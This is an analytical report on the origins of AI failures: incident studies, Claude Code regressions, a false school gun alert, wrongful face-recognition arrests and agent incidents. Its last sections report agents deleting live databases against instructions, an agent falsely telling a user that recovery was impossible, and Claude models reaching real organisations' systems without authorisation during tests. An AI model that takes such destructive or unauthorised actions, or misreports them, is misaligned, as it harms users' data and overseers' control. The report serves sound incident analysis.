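When an incident had several causes, the engineers classified it by the one mentioned first in the incident summary, which was not necessarily the one that happened first. Suppose a burst of requests arrives when the service has too few processors, so the engine runs out of memory and customers' requests time out. The study's rulebook puts a shortage of computing capacity under infrastructure, but exhausted resources and timeouts under the inference engine. The summary might naturally open with the timeouts, and the incident would then be counted under the inference engine, the largest category.

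Five engineers labelled about 31 incidents each. A second round of labelling on 31 incidents gave a chance-corrected agreement of 0.89, close to the maximum of 1. The engineers evidently applied the rule in much the same way, but it could still have led them to the wrong cause.

A bigger limitation is that the study's evidence would normally miss wrong answers from a model. Its counts of error codes add up to 156, the number of incidents, so every incident had one. When a model invents a court case or recommends the wrong dose, the server normally returns the code for success. Ranganathan and colleagues also did not process customers' prompts or the models' answers, so they could not have looked for bad answers directly. Even the invalid outputs in about five of the incidents were problems such as encoding errors.

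An earlier study of Microsoft's services, *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), did include a category for bad output. It examined incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 and sorted the most serious by symptom. Degraded performance accounted for 49.8 per cent, failed deployments for 35.7 per cent and "invalid inference" for 14.5 per cent. A symptom doesn't identify the cause, so the bad output could have come from the trained network or from the software around it.

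People, rather than monitors, detected 38.3 per cent of the incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services, compared with 13.7 per cent in its other cloud services. Users often had to report invalid inference. Immature monitoring probably explains part of the gap, since nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview.

### Faults between components

Many AI products combine a language model with other components, such as a document search engine and tools that the model can use. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collects 150 incidents in such products and sorts them by where the fault began.

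| Category | Example | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | The document index is out of date | 38 | 25.3% |
| Generation | The model invents content when the retrieved documents are poor | 31 | 20.7% |
| Tools | One slow outside service holds up the whole system | 29 | 19.3% |
| Orchestration (deciding which component runs next) | A failed step repeats without end | 28 | 18.7% |
| Integration | Data changes type or encoding between two programs | 24 | 16.0% |

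Flaws in the trained language model would appear under generation, but more than half of the 31 incidents in that category also involved bad input. The published percentages work out to 12 incidents in which the model made things up based on noisy context, and another six in which manipulated context bypassed its safeguards. A better model might have declined to answer from irrelevant documents, so flaws in the model may have contributed to some of these 18.

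The way Paul and Nandy chose their incidents favours faults between components. They included only systems with at least two interacting AI components, and they left out external causes such as cloud outages unless the system's design had made the effects worse. They took 97 of the incidents from 12 open-source projects, including LangChain and LlamaIndex, which programmers use to connect language models to data and tools. Someone with a complaint about a model's answers would be more likely to take it to the model's developer than to one of these projects. The people who classified the incidents also had to identify the failing boundary between components in each one, so a fault entirely within one model fit their scheme poorly.

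They calculated their agreement of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciling their differences, so it doesn't measure how often they would have agreed independently.

At one company, a retrieval fault went unnoticed for nine days, until a user complained. The system used an embedding model to convert each document and question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then retrieved the documents whose lists were most similar to the question's. A scheduled job rebuilt the document index with a different embedding model, but the software kept using the old one for questions. The two sets of numbers no longer matched, and average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The software still retrieved the usual number of documents, and the language model wrote fluent answers from irrelevant ones.

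The model was working but had the wrong input. No component had crashed, so the ordinary health checks found nothing wrong. Paul and Nandy classed 51 per cent of their incidents as silent in this way. These took 4.2 days to detect on average, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

Better checks could find some of these faults sooner. Paul and Nandy built a test system and deliberately introduced faults into it. One of their checks, which the company's system would have failed, required the retrieved documents to have an average similarity of at least 0.62. This check and another, which tested whether answers agreed with the documents, together caught 73 per cent of silent faults. That rate comes from a single test system and could be quite different in real products.

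Another of their examples cannot have happened quite as described. They report that a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 when passed between a Python program and a TypeScript one, and that an equality test then failed and discarded 23 per cent of results. Both languages normally store these two numbers identically, so the test would have passed. The mistake may only be in the retelling, but 53 of the 150 incidents come from anonymised company reports that outsiders cannot check.

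People who run models on their own computers report other problems. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classified 705 failures from the public issue trackers for the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen families of downloadable models. The software and hardware environment caused 45.7 per cent of the failures, and users' own settings caused 25.4 per cent. The program crashed in 61.1 per cent of the failures. People use issue trackers to ask for help when a program will not run, so the trackers probably attract more reports of crashes than of poor answers.

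### Failures that look normal to every monitor

Priyanka Bajaj, an independent researcher, developed a separate classification of silent failures in *Evaluation Blindness* (2026). Bajaj calls a failure "evaluation-blind" if every measurement in use has the same value it would have in a working system. The nine-day retrieval fault fits this description.

Bajaj's data set has 50 incidents, but the frequency figures leave out 14 that are composites based on anonymised company failures. The other 36 come from public sources such as court documents, regulators' files and company post-mortems. Bajaj assigned 13 of them to safety and compliance, 10 to integration, 5 to evaluation, 4 to infrastructure and 4 to model drift, in which a model's outputs change without an update its user knows about. The sixth class, operational failures, has no public examples. Nineteen of the 36 (53 per cent) were silent.

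To check the labels, Bajaj gave the class definitions and 20 incident descriptions to an engineer at Meta, who chose the same class as Bajaj every time. The agreement score was therefore 1.00, but with only 20 incidents the true rate of matching labels could be as low as 83 per cent. Bajaj discloses that the engineer had also written one of the papers the study builds on, so someone with a different background might have agreed less often.

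The classes also mix causes with consequences. In two of the 20 cases, a model had made up legal advice or citations. Both coders recognised the fabrication as the mechanism, but they chose safety and compliance because the result was legal liability. Their agreement shows that two experts can apply the classes consistently, but the 13 incidents under safety and compliance do not show how often a model was at fault. The public incidents also include the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which was conventional software rather than AI.

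### The same model with worse answers

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and related products. The models had not changed, and neither the software that runs them nor the API through which other companies use them was affected.

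| Change | In effect (2026) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Users found the answers less intelligent |
| Removal of old reasoning from idle sessions | 26 March to 10 April | The model repeated itself and made odd choices |
| An instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Scores fell by 3% on one test |

The second change went wrong because of a bug. Claude Code normally sends the model's earlier reasoning back with each new request, so that the model has a record of why it took each step. Anthropic keeps recently processed text in a temporary cache to avoid processing it again, and clears it after a period of inactivity. If a user returned after more than an hour, the model would have to process the conversation again. The engineers decided to reduce the amount of text to process by removing the old reasoning once, when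 the user returned.

Instead, Claude Code kept removing older reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session. Each request told the API to keep only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the model was mid-step, the model lost even the reasoning behind that step. It continued with less and less information about why it had chosen its earlier actions. The shortened conversations also no longer matched the text in the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than they expected.

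Users noticed the problems before Anthropic's tests detected them. They sent examples through a feedback command or posted them online, and one user, Stella Laurenzo, analysed 6,852 files of recorded sessions. According to InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, Laurenzo found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code straight away. Anthropic's account describes similar symptoms but does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims.

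Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff all failed to catch the bug. It only appeared in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and an unrelated change to how reasoning was displayed hid it in most sessions. Many staff were also using a different version from the public one. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. It later had two of its models review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when given enough of the surrounding code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

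Anthropic's tests had also missed the harm from the instruction to write less, which limited the text between the model's actions to 25 words. The company released the instruction after several weeks of testing found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed individual lines from the standing instructions and ran a wider set of tests, one of which showed the 3 per cent drop. The model was the same with and without the line, so this experiment is good evidence that the fault was in the instruction.

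Anthropic deliberately chose the lower reasoning setting. In internal tests, it had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and the company thought the trade-off worthwhile until users objected. Fortune (2026) reported that some customers had cancelled their subscriptions and that others suspected the company of rationing computing power. The suspicion is understandable, because all three changes were meant to reduce the amount of text that the models processed or produced. Anthropic gives other reasons, mainly shorter waits and lower costs for users, which outsiders don't have the records to check.

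Faults can also occur deeper in the serving software, as they did at Anthropic in August and September 2025. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes a routing error that affected 16 per cent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model in the worst hour. A wrong server setting corrupted the output of several models. The third bug, in a compiler that translates the model's calculations into chip instructions, affected the smaller Haiku 3.5 model for almost two weeks.

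One of these bugs lasted from 5 August to 4 September, according to Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), which says detailed reports from users helped isolate the faults. The symptoms differed between types of chip, so the complaints did not suggest a single cause. InfoQ also quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, who criticised the apparent lack of unit tests (automatic checks of small pieces of code). He noted that Anthropic's main remedy was instead to run more evaluations of the models' answers.

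### The counts under the two boundaries

The table recalculates these results, first with only the trained network counted as the model and then with standing instructions and serving software included.

| Records | Incidents | Narrow boundary | Wide boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 | 0 | 150 to 156 (96–100%) |
| Paul and Nandy | 150 | At most 31 (21%) | 31 to 83 (21–55%) |
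| Yu and colleagues | 705 | At most 29% | At least 46% |
| Bajaj, public incidents | 36 | 4 to 22 (11–61%) | 8 to 36 (22–100%) |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Anthropic, 2026 | 3 | 0 | 2 or 3 |

Several results are ranges because the wide boundary is imprecise. Paul and Nandy's upper figure includes orchestration and integration software. It is also unclear whether the bug that removed old reasoning falls inside the boundary, because Claude Code prepares the model's input but does not run the model. Bajaj's ranges are the widest because the safety and evaluation classes do not separate a model's errors from missing checks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) draws an even wider boundary, placing the model, the serving infrastructure and the retrieval software in a single level of "technical component failure".

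Microsoft's 96 per cent is not comparable with the laboratory's 13 to 15 per cent, even though both use a wide boundary. The Padua studies followed a test from the doctor's order to the reported result, but Microsoft's records cover only the time between a request reaching its servers and the response leaving them. They would not show that a customer had entered the wrong data or misread a correct answer.

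### Outages and harm to people

These records mostly count interrupted or degraded service rather than harm to people. Microsoft's severity ratings reflect the effect on customers' use of the service, and its study does not record what customers were using the models for. In the invented hospital, a woman lost the use of her hand because the server ran out of memory. The provider might record that event as one error on one endpoint, the same way it would record a failure that delayed someone's holiday plans.

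The public incidents Bajaj collected are closer to a record of harm, because many come from courts and regulators. But Bajaj chose incidents with documented harm, so the share rated critical or high in severity, 81 per cent, cannot be typical of AI failures in general.

As with MAUDE, a count of incidents does not give a failure rate, because AI incident records rarely include hours of work or numbers of tool calls, according to Pan, Hong and Xie. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports an analysis by the company Ookla of user complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot. Days of major disruption rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, and Claude accounted for 39 of the 51. Ookla counted a day as a major disruption if complaints about a service exceeded ten times that service's median for the whole period. A service that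 gained many users over the period would pass this threshold more often towards the end, even if it was no less reliable for each user.

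## Official inquiries and court cases about single incidents

An official inquiry starts with a person who was harmed and works backwards, whereas a company's fault records usually start with a machine that misbehaved. Investigators can interview staff, ask for messages and training logs, and put events in order to the minute. They can therefore establish who knew what at each point, which news databases and device reports seldom show. Two kinds of incident have left good records of this sort: a false gun alert at a school in Maryland, and wrongful arrests after face-recognition matches. In each, a system produced a wrong or misleading output, and people had a chance to intervene before anyone was harmed.

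### A false gun alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of 20 October 2025, four teenagers were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a lift home from football practice. One of them, 16-year-old Taki Allen, had a bag of crisps. Omnilert software, which searches the school district's security camera images for guns, flagged him as possibly armed. Police officers approached the students with guns drawn, handcuffed them and found no weapon.

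The district's procedure should have prevented this. Trained safety staff review every alert and validate or cancel it, and they call the police only if they validate it. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), other staff, such as principals, receive alerts and cancellations only to keep them informed.

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving several complaints, and reported in November 2025. A year later the four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials. The table's middle column gives the district's timeline. The last column gives allegations from the students' complaint, as described in Raw Story's *Cops swarmed teens with guns drawn* (2026) and in *Omnilert Litigation*, a page by the students' lawyers at the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights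 Under Law.

| Time | Official account | Alleged in the complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues an alert | Omnilert's own reviewers had checked the image and missed the error |
| 7:05 to 7:06 | Two district safety officials and a police safe-schools facilitator review the alert and cancel it | The three recognised the mistake |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer (a police officer assigned to the school), who calls the local precinct | The principal sent a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active |
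| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Six police cars had surrounded the students by 7:21 |

On the official timing, the correct answer had been available for 17 minutes when the police arrived.

### Where the cancellation was lost

Early news coverage reported that the alert had been cancelled and that the principal had not known, and the inquiry added an explanation. According to The Banner, a Baltimore news organisation, the principal opened the alert in a text message, followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the picture. The investigators concluded that someone zooming in on the student's hand on a phone could miss the text message cancelling the alert. The principal told them she noticed that message only after she had watched the video, tried to reach safety staff and spoken to police, who had by then cleared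 the school grounds.

The first loss was therefore a display fault. Omnilert says everyone who received the alert was also notified of the cancellation. The inspector general's account is compatible with this, because someone can receive a message on their phone without reading it.

The second loss occurred in the calls that followed, somewhere between the principal and the patrol car. Three people had rejected the image, but the first officer set out in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon, which no longer included the reasons for doubt. The inspector general counted 15 recipients of the original alert, ten of them in the police department, so the police had probably received the cancellation as well. It is unclear whether any of those ten helped to send the officers.

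The complaint alleges that the resource officer forwarded the screenshot to the police department. If so, somebody there could have examined the picture before the cars left. The complaint also alleges that after the search one officer told the students that "AI is not the best", which suggests that the officers knew by then where the report had come from. When they found out is important to the legal case, because an officer who believes a witness saw a gun has more reason to draw a weapon than one who knows software flagged an image.

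### Missing authority and training

The principal had access to the alert but no authority to validate or cancel it. The district says that administrators with concerns should contact its central safety staff. But a principal could still phone the resource officer instead, and a person looking at what might be a gun outside a school will naturally want to call the police.

It is uncertain whether the principal had learned the procedure. Staff told the investigators that principals and their deputies had received in-person training before the system went live, but the district supplied no attendance logs, so the inspector general could not verify this. The investigators found only a few meetings about the alert system and no individual training. *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026) quotes a broader claim by the students' lawyers, that officials used the technology with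 "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts". If this means that no protocol existed at all, the district's published account contradicts it by describing a protocol that worked for the first two minutes.

The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees alerts in the same format, and holding training twice a year. The district accepted these recommendations and had already retrained its administrators and police partners. Training seems the least dependable of the three, because it relies on somebody remembering a rule while fearing a shooting. Shortening the list of recipients would remove the route by which this alert reached the police. But it could slow the response to a real attack, since a principal who receives no alert cannot tell people in the building to take cover.

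### What the model contributed

The incident began with the software's false alert, the cause of which is disputed. The inspector general's report attributes it to the position and angle of the student's hand rather than to the crisp bag. An Omnilert spokesman, quoted in Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*, blamed unusual lighting, the bag's colours and how Allen was holding it. Bad lighting would be a fault of the input stage. However, the reviewers recognised within two minutes that there was no reason to send police, so the images probably contained enough information for a correct answer, which points to the model more than to the camera.

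The district has received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1 per cent required anyone to notify law enforcement. The lawyers' press release, *Lawyers’ Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), alleges that this alert gave a 90 per cent probability of a gun and that officials knew the system regularly raised false alarms. If both figures are right and such scores were common, a score of 90 per cent did not mean a 90 per cent chance that police needed to be notified. The 1 per cent figure does not measure the model's accuracy, because some of the other alerts may have shown real guns that posed no threat, such as those of police officers.

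The superintendent said that the program "did what it was supposed to do", according to GovTech. WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company* (2026) reports Omnilert's defence that the software sends reviewers anything that could be a gun because missing a real one would be the worst outcome. The company also apologised to the students. Its reasoning about the threshold is sound. A detector that misses few guns will raise many false alarms, and buyers can accept this if they have a reliable way to cancel them. But a design that produces thousands of alerts also creates thousands of opportunities for a cancellation to be missed. Omnilert's choice of threshold therefore affected how much the district's handoffs mattered.

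The inspector general's report does not establish its conclusion that Omnilert "did not show any bias". The reason it gives is that the software analyzes moving objects and not a person's race or gender. But a model can raise more false alarms for one group without receiving race as an input, for example if dark objects are harder to distinguish from dark skin. Checking for this would require comparing false-alarm rates across many students, which an investigation of a single alert cannot do. Allen's grandfather also questioned whether the principal would have called the police about white students. Testing the software would not answer that question, which concerns the use stage.

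### One arrest in Detroit, step by step

The police had minutes to consider the alert at Kenwood, but Detroit police had ten months in the case of Robert Williams, whom they arrested in 2020 for a theft he had not committed. Kashmir Hill (2020) reconstructed the case in the *New York Times* article *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm*, and Williams's later lawsuit added details.

In October 2018, a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop. The shop's camera recorded him in poor light, wearing a baseball cap. Five months later, an examiner at the Michigan State Police used a still from the recording as a probe image, the picture that a face-recognition search tries to match. The software converts the face into a set of numbers, compares them with those for stored photographs and returns the most similar faces as candidates, each with a score. The examiner searched about 49 million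 photographs, including Williams's driving-licence picture, and the software returned him as one of the candidates.

The software ranks faces by similarity, so it can return a list of plausible candidates even when the culprit's photograph is not in the collection. Every name on the list is then wrong, however well the model compares faces. The state police seem to have understood this, because the examiner's report to Detroit carried a warning in capital letters that it was only an investigative lead, not a positive identification, and did not give probable cause to arrest anybody.

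A Detroit detective then put Williams's licence photograph in a line-up of six photographs and showed it to a security contractor who worked for the shop. The contractor, who had watched the recording but had not seen the theft itself, picked Williams.

The police now had a match and an identification, but the identification depended almost entirely on the match. The software had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the recording, and the detective then asked someone who knew the thief only from that recording to choose the closest resemblance. A person guessing at random would have chosen Williams one time in six, and the software's selection must have raised those odds considerably.

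The police obtained a warrant on this basis. Williams's lawyers alleged that the warrant request left out that the contractor was not an eyewitness. Nobody had checked where Williams was at the time of the theft, and he later found a video he had posted from his car at about that time. Officers arrested him in front of his wife and daughters. During questioning he held the shop's picture next to his face, and a detective conceded that the computer had apparently got it wrong. He stayed in custody until that evening, about 30 hours in all. As at Kenwood, the process continued after people with some authority had recognised the error.

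Even an eyewitness may not catch a mistaken face-recognition match. In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. A face-recognition search had produced her name, and the victim then picked her out of a line-up of six photographs. He had seen the people who robbed him, but he had to choose from a set that included someone the software had selected because she resembled a suspect.

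### Rules that police already had

Williams settled with Detroit in June 2024 for $300,000 and changes to police procedure. Officers may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face-recognition result or on a line-up that directly follows one. They need independent and reliable evidence linking a person to the crime before putting that person in a line-up. The city also agreed to train officers and to audit the cases since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain a warrant. A court can enforce the agreement for four years.

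The restriction on line-ups is the most important of these terms. A rule that a match is "only a lead" lets the detective decide what counts as confirmation, and Williams's case already included such a warning. If police must have other evidence before holding a line-up, they cannot use a witness to confirm a suspect whom only the software has picked out.

*Arrested by AI* (2025), a *Washington Post* investigation by MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, examined records from 23 police departments that kept detailed accounts of their face-recognition searches. Fifteen of the departments, in 12 states, had arrested people identified by the software without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases, this violated the department's own policy.

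The figure of 15 out of 23 departments, or 65 per cent, cannot be applied to American police in general, because the journalists could include only departments with usable records, and departments that keep none may behave worse. The figure counts departments with at least one such arrest and is not a rate of wrongful arrests. Some of the people arrested without independent evidence may have been guilty. At the time, the *Post* knew of eight Americans whom police had wrongfully arrested after a match. By June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number linked to the technology at over a dozen.

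Alain Vizcay Osorio spent time in jail in Kentucky after a face-recognition search linked him to a cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges once he showed he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the complaint's allegation that police department policy already allowed such matches to be used only as leads. In November 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss the suit against the detective, and held that the constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". At this stage a judge ordinarily assumes the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling decides a legal question but not what the detective did.

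In July 2025 United States marshals in Tennessee arrested Lipps, a 50-year-old woman, at gunpoint while she was looking after four young children. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that she is suing the city of Fargo, North Dakota, and a detective for $10 million. According to McConvey's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (2026), the complaint alleges that the North Dakota police treated a facial recognition match as probable cause without supporting evidence. The marshals worked for a different organisation in a different state from the detective who had named her. Officers in their position normally receive a warrant, which looks much the same whether it is based on a weak match or on fingerprints.

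A facial recognition match can also come from outside the police. According to Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, a suit over an arrest in Reno, Nevada, concerns police reliance on a private security system, and the city's liability may depend on how it trained its officers. An officer who receives a match from a private business may not know how good the probe image was or how many other candidates the software returned.

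### Which single change would have been enough

Asking which single change would have prevented the harm helps compare causes without choosing one as the real cause. The answers are judgements about events that did not happen, and several changes can each be enough to prevent the harm.

| Change | False gun alert at Kenwood | Arrest of Robert Williams |
|---|---|---|
| Better model | Enough: no alert, so no message to misread | Perhaps: a more accurate search might have left him off the list, but might have returned another innocent man |
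| Better input | Uncertain: better lighting might have helped, but the software may have reacted to the hand's position | Probably: a clear, well-lit face would have made a false match less likely |
| Better handoff | Enough: the principal or the precinct learns of the cancellation before officers leave | Enough: the detective needs other evidence before arranging a line-up |

At Kenwood, a better model would have helped only by preventing this one alert. If Omnilert's software had raised half as many alerts, the district would still have received at least a thousand since 2023, and cancellations would have been no clearer on the principal's phone. Fixing the handoff would have covered all of those alerts. A better model would still help districts without reliable reviewers, and it would reach every school that uses the product.

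Fixing a handoff can also create risks. The students' lawyers propose that the dispatch system automatically record cancellations and that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending officers. At Kenwood the precinct received a report of a person with a weapon, so this check would have worked only if somebody had connected the report with the alert. A dispatcher who makes that connection too readily might dismiss a real gunman at a school where software had raised a false alarm ten minutes earlier. It would be safer to tell officers about the cancellation and let them approach more cautiously, which would probably still have kept them from drawing their guns on the students.

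Better input matters more when the software misses a real gun. In January 2025 a student shot and killed another student at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert, and the software raised no alert for the gun. The school district attributed this to the shooter's position relative to the cameras. No review procedure could have caught the miss, because there was no alert to review.

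### What inquiries are likely to find

The Maryland inquiry began because people complained about armed police surrounding schoolchildren. Nobody opened an inquiry into the thousands of alerts that ended quietly. Some of those may have come close to the same outcome, and reviewers may have cancelled others too slowly or after nearly making the wrong decision. The investigated cases therefore cannot be used to estimate how often handoffs fail across all false alerts. If a principal had forwarded one cancelled alert in 2,000, the procedure would have worked 99.95 per cent of the time, yet the inquiry would have described the same failure.

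Some model errors are also more likely to reach court than others. When a false face recognition match leads to an arrest, there is a warrant, a jail record and a person with a strong reason to sue. If a search instead misses a culprit whose photograph is in the database, the police have no suspect. Only the false match can lead to a wrongful-arrest suit, and only after somebody has acted on it, so almost all court cases about face recognition involve a human decision after the model's output.

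Investigators also tend to focus on what they have authority over. An education inspector can recommend that a district change its training or who receives alerts, but cannot retrain Omnilert's network. All the recommendations that The Banner reported concern how people receive and respond to alerts. In a suit over an arrest, the court has to decide whether an officer had probable cause, which it can do without learning why the software matched two faces. An inquiry with no interest in protecting a manufacturer can therefore still emphasise human error, as the device manufacturers' reports did for other reasons.

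Hindsight makes this worse, because investigators who know the outcome may judge a person too harshly and recommend more care rather than a redesigned screen. The principal received the cancellation as one text among others, and may have been doing something else when it arrived. In hindsight, it is the most important message of the evening and hard to imagine missing. The inspector general partly avoided this bias by examining how a phone displays the alert.

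The students' suit may correct some of the imbalance, because it accuses Omnilert of negligence as well as the school and police. If the case reaches discovery, the company may have to produce the image, the score, the threshold and any notes by its reviewers. These would help establish whether the model's error was unusual and whether the alleged first review took place. A settlement could prevent this. Detroit's settlement with Williams changed police procedure, but no trial tested the two sides' accounts of the search, the line-up and the warrant.

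A single well-investigated case can refute a general claim, though it cannot show how common a type of failure is. Companies and public bodies often present human review as the safeguard against a model's mistakes. At Kenwood, four teenagers were handcuffed even though the review was fast and correct.

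## Incidents with AI agents that act on their own outputs

At Kenwood, several people could have stopped the process in the 19 minutes between the false alert and the arrival of the police. An AI agent can act on its output immediately, without a person in between. In April 2026, an agent deleted a company's live database and its backups in nine seconds. After such incidents, companies and outside investigators often disagree about whether the agent behaved badly or people had given it too much access, though in the best-documented cases both were true. Experiments by Anthropic suggest that the choice of model greatly affects how often an agent does harm, but Anthropic also believes that proper isolation would have prevented its own incidents entirely.

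### What an agent takes over from people

The insurance report *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) emphasises that agents "take consequential actions in the world" with little or no human oversight. An agent works in a loop. Software sends the model a task and a list of tools, such as a command line or a database. The model writes a request to use one of them, the software carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. In the Anthropic incidents described below, each run of this loop involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

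Each turn of an agent's loop has its own input, model and use stages, and the model does part of the work in all three. In the invented hospital, software attached another patient's old scan, which was an input fault, and the radiologist left a message for a doctor whose shift had ended, which was a use fault. Suppose an agent with access to the scan archive, staff rota and messaging system did both tasks instead. If it picked the wrong scan from a correctly labelled archive and messaged the wrong doctor despite an accurate rota, both would be model faults. The model would then account for three of the eleven faults instead of one, although the hospital would be no more dangerous than before.

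People still choose an agent's task, decide what it can read or change, isolate it from other systems and monitor what it does. Mistakes in these steps occur outside the model. For example, Ezell and colleagues classify excessive access to tools as a contextual cause, separate from an agent's own errors of understanding or judgement.

An agent also produces much of its own input, which makes faults harder to locate. If the model writes down a false conclusion at step 3 and acts on it at step 40, the action at step 40 may be reasonable given the input at that point. An investigator who examines only the final action would miss the original mistake.

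### Three deletions

All three of these incidents happened in ordinary use rather than in a safety test.

| Incident | What the agent did | What made it possible | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing | An agent meant for development could alter live data | Separate databases for development and live use |
| Amazon, December 2025 | Reportedly deleted and recreated part of a live system | An engineer had broader permissions than expected | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems |
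| PocketOS, April 2026 | Deleted a live database and its backups | The agent had access to live infrastructure, and deletion took effect immediately | A 48-hour period in which deletions can be undone |

Jason Lemkin was using Replit's programming agent during a "code freeze", a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. SFist (2025) quotes his complaint that the agent deleted the entire database anyway. According to Fortune (2025), the agent then told him that restoring an earlier version would not work. He recovered the data himself, so that statement was false. If he had believed it, this second model error could have made the loss permanent.

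Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. His main remedy was to separate the development database from the live one. Replit's current documentation describes an agent that works on a development database and can, for most apps, read live data through a read-only copy. This setup protects the live data even if the model ignores an instruction such as a code freeze. The agent's disregard for the freeze still looks like a model fault, unless the surrounding software had dropped the instruction from the model's input, which could be confirmed only from the logs.

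The agent's own explanation cannot establish what caused its behaviour. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and rated the event 95 out of 100 for severity. A language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour when asked, whether or not that account describes the actual cause.

The Amazon case involved Kiro, the company's own programming agent. The Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* cites four people familiar with the matter, who said Kiro had concluded it should "delete and recreate the environment". This caused a 13-hour interruption to a service that shows customers what they are spending. Employees said the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the engineers using them, and that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which such changes normally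 require.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It stressed that the interruption affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It also told the Financial Times that Kiro asks for authorisation by default and that AI's involvement was a coincidence.

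The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. In both, the permissions were too broad, and Amazon's statement does not deny that Kiro chose the deletion. Amazon explains why the deletion was possible, and the newspaper's sources explain why it happened. An engineer with the same permissions could have deleted the environment, but might have been less likely to choose to. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation based on access. The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and outsiders cannot check either account against the internal post-mortem.

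They also disagree about a second outage, which employees linked to an older AI tool. Amazon told the Financial Times that this incident was also user error and did not affect a "customer facing AWS service". Amazon later called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false".

Sources disagree about what caused the failure at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision". Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, says the failure began with the agent's access to live infrastructure. The company's founder, Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, blames the agent, the cloud provider Railway and an industry that markets safety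 faster than it delivers it.

Railway's design also contributed to the incident. Tom's Hardware quotes the company's explanation that a deletion made through its dashboard could be undone for 48 hours, while one sent through its API took effect immediately. People mostly use dashboards and software uses APIs, so the delay protected against a person's hasty mistake but not an agent's. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to its API.

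None of the changes in the table involved retraining a model. This is weak evidence about what caused the incidents, because each company fixed what it controlled. Railway could delay deletions but could not alter Claude, the Anthropic model the agent used.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. The models were taking tests in which they had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs, six of which were involved. It judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure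 than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.)

In September Anthropic added a fourth incident and withdrew that judgement. It now attributed the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. It admitted that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The new explanation is somewhat more credible than the old one because it is less flattering to Anthropic's product.

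It also rests on better evidence, because Anthropic restarted the models from particular points in the original runs, changed the information they were given, and compared what they did next. This resembles the corrected-input test for separating model faults from input faults. The results differed between the models.

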